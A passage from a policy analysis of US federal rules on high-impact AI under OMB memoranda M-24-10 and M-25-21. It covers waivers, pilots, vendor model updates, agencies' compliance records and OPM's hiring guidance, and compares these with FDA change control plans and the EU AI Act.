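- The CAIO has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

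M-24-10 had no comparable exemption. It encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing, and it excluded only AI that an agency was evaluating for purchase or testing for compliance, generally not in real-world conditions.

OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. A two-month trial on 200 disability claims clearly fits the exemption, but a year-long trial on every claim is hard to call limited. An agency also cannot easily use the exemption to keep a deployed tool running after a vendor's update. The use case is no longer "proposed" because the agency has already been using AI to recommend disability decisions, even though the model may be new.

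### Waivers

The CAIO must coordinate a waiver with other relevant officials and cannot delegate the decision. Both memoranda allow a waiver only if complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

Neither expense alone nor a vendor's refusal to cooperate is a ground for a waiver, although either might contribute to an impediment. The test also concerns the consequences of carrying out the practice. Suppose the benefits agency has not retested the disability model and wants a waiver because switching the model off would delay 10,000 claims a month. Its case is weak because retesting would not cause that delay. The agency could reply that it cannot retest in time, so complying would require switching the model off. OMB does not address that argument, but accepting it would reward an agency for starting late.

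A waiver has no fixed end date, but the CAIO must certify it every year and may revoke it at any time. If the benefits agency moved its translation tool from letters to live telephone calls, the CAIO would have to reassess any waiver for the tool because its context had changed. A new model in the same setting might not require reassessment.

Some agencies add their own restrictions on waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. In its plan for complying with M-24-10, GSA (2025) required approval from both a board and the CAIO, and said a waiver could be revoked if unforeseen risks emerged. At the IRS, a team of specialists and a data board review each request before it goes to the Treasury Department's CAIO. However, the IRS lets its own chief data officer certify pilots. This is consistent with M-25-21, which forbids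 delegation in its paragraph on waivers but not in the one on pilots.

A waiver under M-25-21 probably can't excuse an agency from having to stop using a system when the risk is unacceptable. The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) may waive requirements in the section on high-impact AI, but the duty to cease use is in the overview. In M-24-10, OMB listed that duty among the minimum practices, so a CAIO could in theory have waived it.

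### Compliance after a vendor's update

Suppose the vendor replaces the disability model on 1 March, and staff notice within two days. Under the impact assessment, they have until 1 April to rerun the 500 test claims. On 20 March, the results show that agreement with the senior examiners has fallen from 90% to 80%, below the agency's minimum of 85%. By then the new model has made recommendations on about 6,000 claims and got about 600 more of them wrong than the old model would have.

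There is a good argument that the use became non-compliant on 1 March. An agency must test a high-impact use and assess its impact before deployment, and the agency had done neither for the new model. A significant modification also, by definition, makes earlier evaluations misleading. M-25-21 has no grace period for a use that is "not compliant", so on this reading the agency should have stopped using the model as soon as staff noticed the change.

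The better reading is that a use case stays compliant after a significant modification while the agency promptly follows its own reassessment rules. OMB regulates use cases, not models, and the agency tested and assessed this one before deploying it. M-25-21 also requires the agency to describe in advance how it will reassess the AI "following significant modifications". OMB would have had little reason to leave that process to agencies if every significant modification required them to stop using the AI. M-24-10 did not generally require agencies to suspend use during reassessment either.

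Staff ran the 20 March test as the file required, so the failed result does not mean that the agency skipped a practice. The agency now has to deal with the model's poor performance. It should follow its plan to discontinue the model until it has fixed the problem, and it must stop using the model permanently if it can't reduce the risk.

If staff had not run the test by 1 April, the agency would have broken a rule in its own impact assessment. Agencies should have to follow the rules they write, so the system would not meet a minimum practice and the agency would have to stop using it. The table applies the same reasoning to other situations.

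| Situation after an update | Must the agency stop? |
|---|---|
| The impact assessment has no reassessment requirements | Yes, and it should have stopped before the update |
| The agency did not design its monitoring to detect changes | Yes, and it should have stopped before the update |
| Staff are reassessing the new model on schedule | Probably not, but the text is unclear |
| The new model performs poorly, but the agency can fix it | Probably, until it has done so |
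| The agency can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Yes |
| The agency misses a deadline in its own file | Probably |
| The file sets no deadline, and the agency delays | Unclear |

The last situation is the most worrying because an agency can create it by writing a vague file. If the reassessment element says only that staff will retest the model "as appropriate", there is no specific date on which the use becomes non-compliant. If the file had barred untested versions, staff would have had to stop using the disability model on 3 March, more than two weeks before they had the test results.

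### Going back, narrowing the use or working by hand

The simplest way to stop using a bad update is to return to the version the agency approved. The original tests and signature would then apply again, as long as the filters and settings had not changed too. But the vendor may have retired the old version, and OMB encourages but does not require agencies to negotiate a right to return to it. The vendor of a packaged chatbot may never have offered a choice of versions. Even if the old version is still available, it may have the security flaw that the update fixed.

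The agency could instead restrict the use. If the update has made the model worse only on psychiatric claims, examiners can decide those by hand and keep using the recommendations for the rest. This works when testing has shown where the errors are, but not when the agency hasn't tested the new model, because the remaining claims would still depend on an untested model. It also fails when the errors are spread across all kinds of claims, or when the software cannot separate psychiatric claims from others before the model reads them.

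An agency could also restrict the system by giving its output less weight in decisions. Examiners could decide each disability claim from the full file and see the model's recommendation only afterward, as a check. The output might then no longer be a principal basis for the decision, under OPM's reasoning on hiring tools as reported by FedScoop. But examiners would save much less time, and an agency with a backlog would be tempted to let them see the recommendation first.

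Reverting to manual work avoids the model's errors but requires more staff. If reading the full file takes half an hour longer than reading the model's summary, 10,000 claims a month would require another 5,000 hours, or about 33 full-time examiners. An agency that reduced its staff after buying the model would not have them, and examiners hired since then might never have decided a claim without the model.

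Federal staffing cuts have made this problem more likely. The IRS unit that detects fraudulent refunds had lost 18% of its staff by May 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IRS faces major management challenges in FY 2026*. The Treasury's tax inspector general estimated that such losses might let through nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds in the next filing season. Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts* reports that the IRS expected to make up for some of its staff losses by scanning paper returns, but that the scanning project was already late. The cuts can also make an AI tool useless. FedScoop quotes an IRS official who thought the agency might shelve a model that selects returns for audit, because the program "may no longer have staff to conduct the audits".

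Slow manual decisions also harm claimants, particularly people who can't pay rent while they wait. An agency might reasonably keep a slightly worse model for two weeks if the alternative were a three-month delay for everyone. The delay is a much weaker excuse if the agency has had a year to prepare a fallback. It could test the fallback by having one office decide claims without the model for a few days each year.

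### Who can make an agency stop

OMB can ask an agency at any time for proof that it has carried out the minimum practices, including in periodic reviews and through the annual inventory. M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a non-compliant tool. OMB has informal power because it prepares the president's budget, but the memorandum does not make funding depend on compliance.

Agencies must also send OMB a compliance plan and publish it every two years until 2036. CSOSA (2025), the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, reproduces OMB's instructions in its plan. An agency that expects to use no covered AI must send a signed letter explaining how it reached that conclusion and how often it will check again. The plans of EPA (2025), HHS (2025) and OPM each have a section on terminating non-compliant AI. OMB can learn from such plans how an agency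 intends to stop using a tool, but it would need other evidence to learn that the agency should have stopped using a particular one.

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, are more likely to find that evidence. They can publish their findings and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to stop using a system. So far they seem to have treated missing practices as something to correct while the AI stays in use. ExecutiveGov reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general found no documented impact assessment for two of five deployed high-impact uses at the IRS. Under M-25-21, the IRS should have stopped those two uses by 3 April 2026 unless it had waivers. The inspector general instead recommended completing the assessments, and the IRS promised to do so by November, seven months after the deadline.

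The Agriculture Department's inspector general found that the department had missed the same deadline. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* describes reforms planned for June through December 2026 and mentions no order to suspend the AI until then. An inspector general can also challenge an agency's judgment of which uses are high-impact. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, but its inspector general later concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

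GAO can audit both the agencies and OMB, but it too can only make recommendations. When it made two to OMB about privacy in March 2026, OMB offered no comment, MeriTalk reports. GAO can also see uses that are missing from the public inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 126 active uses at the IRS, 65 of which were exempt from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were research and development.

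Congress has the most power because it can question officials, withhold money or prohibit a particular use by law. It has required the compliance plans by statute, so OMB cannot drop them on its own. But the duty to stop using AI that lacks the minimum practices comes from OMB, and a later director could rescind it as Vought rescinded M-24-10.

Neither memorandum gives the public any rights, so a claimant cannot sue to enforce M-25-21, even if she learns that the benefits agency kept using its disability model without reassessing it. She can appeal her own denial, but winning would not stop the agency from using the same model to decide everyone else's claims.

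## What have agencies actually done?

Agencies have labelled several hundred AI uses as regulated and have reported the required practices for many of them. But nine in ten regulated uses needed an extension at the first deadline, and shortly after the second, five departments had published no update. The public record shows which steps an agency claims to have taken, but very little about how it checks models already in use. The most detailed evidence on such checks comes from an inspector general's review of chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where staff were using unregulated tools to write medical notes.

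### The first deadline, December 2024

By 16 December 2024, two weeks after M-24-10's deadline, agencies had reported just over 1,700 AI uses and labelled 227 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting. OMB had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 uses, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and finish impact assessments. OMB considered each agency's justification and plan, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

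Agencies were better prepared than the number of extensions suggests. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, wrote that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the regulated uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. At least 160 of the 206 uses with extensions must therefore have had an impact assessment already, and many were probably missing only one or two practices. Martorana also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", but nine in ten regulated uses received one.

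The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported a much better result. Its Chief AI Officer said he had personally reviewed all 29 of its deployed regulated uses, issued no waivers and needed only five extensions, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it’s using AI*. These numbers are slightly inconsistent with the government-wide ones, because if 24 of the department's uses had no extension, at most 203 of the 227 could have had one. The two counts probably come from lists compiled at slightly different times. By 23 January 2025, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* had grown to 2,133 uses, 351 of them regulated.

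Neither the CIO Council nor Martorana reported how many uses agencies had shut down. Only about 21 uses had to comply fully or stop in December 2024, so few agencies faced that choice. Before the longest extensions ran out, OMB replaced the memorandum and set a new deadline of April 2026.

### The 2025 inventory

The combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares that total with the December 2024 count and reports a 105% increase. FedScoop makes the fairer comparison, with the revised count from January 2025, and reports an increase of nearly 70%. NASA's decision to report research uses accounts for 407 of the 1,478 added entries. Without NASA, the increase would be about 51%.

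Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact, and VA alone reported 215 of those. Brookings calculates in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that the share of regulated uses in the inventory fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although their number rose. The share varies widely between agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported the most uses of any agency, 447, but labelled very few of them high-impact, which FedScoop found surprising for a department responsible for public health.

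Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies said who had developed the AI. Some of those contractors will have delivered a model that never changes, so vendors' updates can affect only a smaller share. But Government Executive counted 102 entries that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. An entry that names only Copilot stays accurate when Microsoft changes the underlying model, so it doesn't show the change.

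Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk-mitigation information. It gives no separate figure for monitoring, so an entry could count as incomplete only because it omitted appeals. The figure also seems to predate some updates that agencies made around the April deadline. VA says it has completed the fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The whole inventory has only 445 high-impact uses at any stage, so counting those 90 as complete would put the incomplete share below 80%.

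### The second deadline, April 2026

After the deadline of 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table gives the most informative results.

| Agency | Status of its high-impact uses | Changes around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| VA | All nine compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed uses | Retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | One use, with monitoring protocols and independent review unfinished | Removed uses that did not meet the requirements |
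| Labor | One use, which removes personal information, with all practices in place | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| State | Two uses, with no information on appeals for either | Retired a third use, previously a pilot |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One deployed use that did not yet meet all the requirements | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | No deployed uses after reclassification | Reclassified two uses, including Copilot tools, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
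| GSA | Inventory does not sort uses by risk | Reported no terminations |

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress. If the tool was already in service, NASA should have switched it off until the monitoring was ready. EPA's deployed use had the same problem. The State Department's gap in its appeals may be less serious, because M-25-21 requires an appeal process only "when appropriate".

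The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not replied to FedScoop or posted updated inventories when it published its article. A partial government shutdown had limited work at Homeland Security for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

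A shortage of specialists may explain some of the delay. Brookings found only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. These specialists would also have to run any regression tests after a vendor changed its model.

Waivers have been very rare. FedScoop described only one, in which the Energy Department's CAIO waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also labels the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Anex-Ries expects more waivers as agencies get used to the process, and thinks they will be a useful sign of how well it is working.

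Terminations are harder to count because agencies rarely give their reasons. The Labor Department said that it had paused or discontinued any use that failed federal standards, which suggests that some did. When VA or the State Department retires a tool, outsiders can't tell whether it failed the minimum practices, cost too much or wasn't useful.

### Homeland Security's late update

DHS posted its update in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and has now generally filled in their risk management fields. Anex-Ries asked what happened between April and July with tools that previously lacked this information. The department may have had the practices in place but reported them late, or it may have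 run non-compliant tools for three months.

Some of the changes are hard to defend. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an app that lets travelers verify their identity, gave no reason, and erased the risk management information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the department had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted every safeguard field for the tool, all of which had read "in-progress". A tool that has operated for most of a year doesn't obviously qualify for the pilot exemption.

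ICE also disclosed that a high-impact translation service, developed with Microsoft Azure and used in immigration interviews, had been running since June 2025. Its January inventory had listed the service as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of CDT praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the mitigation, but objected that the public had learned of the tool a year late. An interview translation can matter as much as a letter from the benefits agency, and an outside company can change the model used for either.

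Other changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but it called an appeal process "not applicable" even though the tool might affect whether someone can travel. The uses that the department retired included three high-impact tools. One was ICE's Hurricane Score, in use since 2019, which rated from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. The department did not explain why it retired the score, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended.

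### What the entries can prove

A blank or unfinished field is fairly good evidence that something is missing, because an agency has little reason to make itself look worse than it is. NASA's admission about its monitoring is more informative than another agency's completed field. "Yes" in a monitoring field could mean that staff run hundreds of test cases every quarter, or that they wait for complaints. The field also doesn't show whether the agency would notice if a vendor introduced a new model.

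Auditors who checked the documents behind such claims have found gaps, such as the missing impact assessments at the IRS. GAO has recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its AI inventory, and still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026. Many inventory entries are also too vague to check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the Justice Department described only as "text".

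Even agencies that monitor their AI well lack clear guidance on what to measure. GAO found that OMB had fully addressed two privacy challenges, improving workforce skills and expanding the use of AI systems with privacy protections, but neither concerns how to audit a model. So two agencies could both report that they monitor for privacy problems while checking different things.

The entries are least useful for learning about changes vendors make. Even when an entry names a model, as NASA's does with Claude Sonnet 3.5, it does not show when the agency last tested the model or what would lead the agency to test it again.

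### Why uses lose the high-impact label

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Agencies had labelled 207 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, and 175 of those (85%) became high-impact in 2025. The other 32 lost their regulated status, including nine Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Eight uses gained that status. FedScoop counted 110 uses in the 2025 inventory that agencies had "presumed high-impact but determined not".

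A downgrade can have several innocent explanations. OMB changed the definition, so a tool that "significantly influenced" decisions in 2024 may not be a principal basis for them now. Staff may have applied the label too widely at first. The Energy Department's Copilot tools may be an example, since an assistant that only helps researchers write emails would not meet the definition. An agency may also have narrowed what a tool does, which is a good way to reduce its risk.

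Staff also read the definition of "high-impact" differently. Brookings found that ICE marked uses as not high-impact when their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. CBP, in the same department, kept the high-impact label on such uses but noted that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. CBP's approach better fits the wording of M-25-21, "*a* principal basis".

Some agencies may have removed the high-impact label because doing so is much less work than carrying out the required practices. Several changed their labels just as the deadline arrived, but timing alone proves little, since a careful agency would also review its labels then. In more than half of the downgrades Brookings found, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision, which outsiders usually can't check. CBP's deletions look the most suspicious because the agency removed evidence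 that would have helped others judge its decision.

An agency's reason for downgrading a tool deserves more trust when it describes how staff use the tool. When DHS downgraded its use of a consular database, it said that officers use it to search visa applicants' records and that no decision depends mainly on the output. An auditor could test that by watching officers work. The department's explanation for ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, is weaker. FedScoop reports that the department says the tool only produces "normalized address data". If officers use an address to decide which home to visit, the output could greatly affect the person who lives there.

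Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to M-24-10, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would leave less room for evasion, but it would cover many trivial tools, such as one that sorts a caseworker's files by date. OMB would need another way to exempt them.

### OPM's advice on hiring tools

On 27 August 2026, OPM applied the "principal basis" test to hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises agencies that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact:

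- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
- helping officials evaluate applicants, including by screening résumés
- checking a hiring file for missing documents before a final offer
- analyzing completed hiring in the aggregate

OPM wrote the memo because agencies were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. OPM consulted OMB, but the memo gives OPM's own views, and each agency must still make and document its own determination. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

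OPM determines whether a model's output is a principal basis for a decision by looking at what actually justifies the decision. Suppose a model summarizes an application and recommends rejecting it for lack of experience. If the official reads the whole application, reaches her own conclusion and cites the evidence for it, her reasoning justifies the rejection and the model's output is not a principal basis. If she approves the recommendation without checking it, or just restates the model's reasons, the use is high-impact even though a person signed the decision.

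Kupor extends this reasoning to tools that score and rank candidates. Such a tool can avoid the high-impact label if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and can justify the result from the underlying record. This part of the memo is harder to accept, because an official with 400 applications will probably read the top 20 carefully and may never open the other 380, leaving the ranking to decide the outcome for those applicants.

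In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries called the guidance a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. His main objection was that a tool can assess, summarize and recommend candidates, and so clearly influence who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices. He also stressed that labeling a tool high-impact does not prohibit its use. OPM makes the same point in the memo, which weakens its case for avoiding the label.

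OPM's reading is fair, since OMB itself allows AI in a high-impact field to fall outside the definition. But it depends on how officials behave after the agency has made its determination. They may read every application carefully in the first month and trust the model by the sixth. Fewer rules would force the agency to notice this change if it had not labelled the tool high-impact, since that label would require it to monitor the tool and assess the staff who operate it.

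The memo includes some protection against this. Agencies must establish the accuracy of résumé screening through sampling and quality checks, with particular attention to cases that would remove an applicant. They must also verify, before deployment and periodically afterward, that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, whether or not the use is high-impact. OPM bases this requirement on existing hiring law, so the "where feasible" qualifier in M-25-21 does not weaken it.

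OPM's optional model wording goes further than OMB on vendors' updates. An agency that adopts it promises to revisit its determination after "a material change to the tool, criteria, workflow, or context", or if audits show that officials are not reviewing the record as documented. The sample waiver has a similar trigger and an annual reassessment. If a vendor replaced the model behind a résumé screener, an agency using OPM's wording would first have to find out about the replacement and then decide whether the change was material.

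### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

General-purpose chatbots are difficult to label as high-impact or not because one tool can serve thousands of purposes. OMB's deputy director for management told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported deploying a major chatbot in 2025, according to FedScoop. VA lets its staff use two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information, and it labelled neither high-impact.

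The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) examined how clinical staff use these tools. VA employees had shared 135 prompts in an internal app. Of the 79 clinical prompts, 56 were for writing notes and 17 for summarizing care. VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, and had labelled it high-impact. Staff could therefore produce similar notes with the regulated scribe or the unregulated chat tools.

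VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users are responsible for how they use the output. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go into a medical record. The argument about users' responsibility also applies to Ambient AI Scribe, so it can't justify treating the chatbots differently. VA's leaders had some support in M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. But OMB's requirements depend on how a tool is used rather than which product it is, and the uses presumed to be high-impact include patient diagnosis and treatment.

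The inspector general's staff used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents for the report. They checked the output against the sources and concluded that this use was not high-impact, since they did not rely on AI as the principal basis for decisions. The same product can be put to high-impact use in one office and not in another, so an agency that classifies a chatbot once for all its users, as VA did, is likely to misclassify some of their uses.

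VA had no good way to learn how often its chatbots made mistakes. The inspector general cites a study that found a 1.5% hallucination rate in AI-written clinical notes, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That study did not test VA's tools or prompts. The inspector general also searched VA's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and nothing marked which records a chatbot had helped write. If an update made Copilot start leaving out patients' allergies, VA could not identify the affected notes.

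When the inspector general examined Copilot Chat, the tool could not search the web, so its knowledge was out of date. VA later reported that web search was on. Web search might improve notes by giving the model current medical guidance, or make them worse by drawing on unreliable websites. For a high-impact use, VA would have had to consider whether adding web search was a significant modification. But VA had not labelled any clinical use of Copilot Chat high-impact, so the minimum practices did not require tests before or after the change.

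None of this contradicts VA's claim to have completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, because those uses did not include the clinical use of these chatbots.

The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) had already warned in January that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VA responded by adding a patient safety representative to its AI assessment subcommittee, and it is working with the Defense Department to add an AI category to the reporting system they share. In its reply to the June report, VA fully accepted two of the three recommendations and accepted the third in principle. It promised performance tests before deployment, impact assessments and ongoing monitoring for general-purpose tools in clinical use. It also promised to update its list of such tools as new capabilities become available,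 but did not say whether a new model behind an existing tool would count. VA aims to finish this work by April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline.

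## How do other rules control changes after approval?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to an AI medical device when it approves the device itself. For most other important changes, the manufacturer has to apply again. In the European Union, the company that provides a high-risk AI system will have to assess it again after an unplanned change that affects its compliance or purpose, but this rule does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Under M-25-21, each agency writes its own rules for what happens after a change, so it could adopt much of both approaches.

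### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's authorization to sell medical software that reads scans. If it later changes the software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to make a new submission. That is slow for a company that wants to retrain its model every few months, so the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

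The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan should contain:

- a description of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) adds detail from a related draft that covers all devices. Under that draft, the manufacturer lists each modification and the reason for it, and sets the success criteria in advance. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says the protocol should also cover user training and monitoring after release.

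A change control plan can't give open-ended approval for future changes. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the FDA's advice to include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on adults' brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan covers one change, retraining the same model on scans from more hospitals. Under the protocol, the company tests each retrained version on 1,000 scans kept out of training, 300 of which show bleeding. The authorized version found 276 of the 300 (92%). A new version must find at least as many without raising more false alarms.

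If a retrained version finds 285 and doesn't raise more false alarms, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. If it finds only 270, the company can't release it under the plan, and hospitals keep the old version.

The company then decides to offer the software for children. The FDA Group lists new patient populations among the changes that do not suit a plan, along with fixes for safety problems and most changes that may need new clinical data. The company therefore must make a new submission with evidence from children's scans. It can keep selling the adult version while the FDA decides.

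Under FDA rules, many small changes to AI-enabled medical device software need neither a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) nor a new submission. Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that PCCPs are only for modifications that would otherwise require a new submission.

In slides on generative AI, the FDA says planned changes are permissible "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later, and the old version should be fit to stay in use if an update fails its test.

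The FDA's approach is harder to apply to a device built on a commercial language model, because the manufacturer can't describe a model that another company has not yet released the way it can describe how it will retrain its own. A plan to "adopt the vendor's next version" would probably be too vague. The manufacturer could perhaps specify the tests that any successor must pass, but the FDA would have to accept a much less specific description of the change. According to its slides, the FDA may also require a performance monitoring plan for some generative AI devices, so a change control plan does not necessarily replace monitoring.

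### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly to companies and places most duties for a high-risk system on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the Act would cover a European version of the benefits agency's disability model.

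A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. OMB's definition has no exception for planned changes, so a vendor's update can be a significant modification even if the agency predicted it.

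In a conformity assessment, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, including benefits decisions, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body may have to take part in assessing biometric systems and many physical products that contain AI.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the only user is an existing customer, according to the text in *Article 43.4* (myctrl.tools). Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company need not repeat tests of aspects that the modification did not affect. After replacing a language model, a provider would have to test accuracy again but could probably reuse evidence that officials can switch the system off.

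The Act does not make clear how much a change must affect compliance for the rule to apply. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Read strictly, that would cover a server upgrade that changed no recommendations. Schnurr thinks routine updates should normally fall outside the rule. He suggests that regulators publish lists of changes that do and do not count, and periodically check whether small updates have added up to a substantial one. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a lighter rule, supported or gave input on his paper, but the check he proposes on small updates would add to their work.

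#### Changes planned in advance

The Act expressly exempts predetermined changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider has assessed the changes in advance and documented them. Schnurr also considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a job-screening product, significantly affecting the product's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the change was anticipated in the initial assessment.

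Providers therefore have a reason to define the initial assessment broadly. In the US, the FDA can refuse a vague plan before the device goes on sale. A European provider that assesses its own benefits software could write that it will "upgrade the model periodically", and nobody outside the company would have to approve that wording first. Regulators could challenge it later, but by then the new model might have affected thousands of claims.

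A plan for changing one system can also overlook the effects on another. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses one AI tool to estimate the risks of surgery, and another uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The company that makes the first tool improves its model under an approved plan, but this slightly changes what the estimates mean, so the second tool gets worse even though nobody has changed it. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its translation tool supplied medical records to the disability model. A new translation model could change recommendations on claims even if it passed its own test.

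#### What a model supplier owes the provider

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a high-risk tool, such as one that ranks job applicants. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must generally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

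Companies that supply a model for use in a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider on the information, access and help they will give it. The amendments allow fines for breaking either duty. A US agency has no such legal power over a model developer, so it must rely on its contract. But Schnurr finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies should notify each other of modifications, so a European provider may also need a contract term to make sure it learns of a new model in time.

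#### When the rule starts to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from these dates:

| Systems | Start date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
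| Older systems intended for public authorities, even if unchanged | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in service on the relevant start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward. The regulation does not define a significant change, but replacing the language model behind a tool would very likely qualify. A European benefits agency could have until 2030 to comply if its supplier changed models in November 2027, but would have to comply at once if the supplier did so in January 2028. In practice, few tools built on commercial models could remain exempt until 2030, because vendors retire most model versions well before then.

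Nobody has yet had to repeat a conformity assessment under this rule, so there is no evidence of how well it works. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements.

### How the three approaches compare

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
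|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The manufacturer | The provider, or a customer that becomes one | The agency |
| What triggers action | A change in the plan, or another change that needs a submission | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | A significant modification |
| Evidence needed | Results that meet the plan's criteria, or a new submission | A new conformity assessment | Whatever the agency's reassessment rules require |
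| Who checks it from outside | The FDA reviews the plan or the new submission | Often nobody beforehand | Nobody beforehand |
| May the old version stay in use? | Generally yes | Generally yes, since its original assessment still covers it | Yes, if the vendor still offers it |

Under the FDA and EU rules, a company should keep an important update out of use until it has the required evidence, so customers stay on the approved version during any delay. A federal agency often can't rely on this, because its vendor may switch models on its own schedule. If the agency is slow to test the new model, claimants get an untested version in the meantime.

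### What an agency could adopt now

Agencies could put most of a change control plan in the reassessment element of the impact assessment without new authority. OMB has not suggested this, and the adaptation below is an inference from the memo's text, not an established federal practice.

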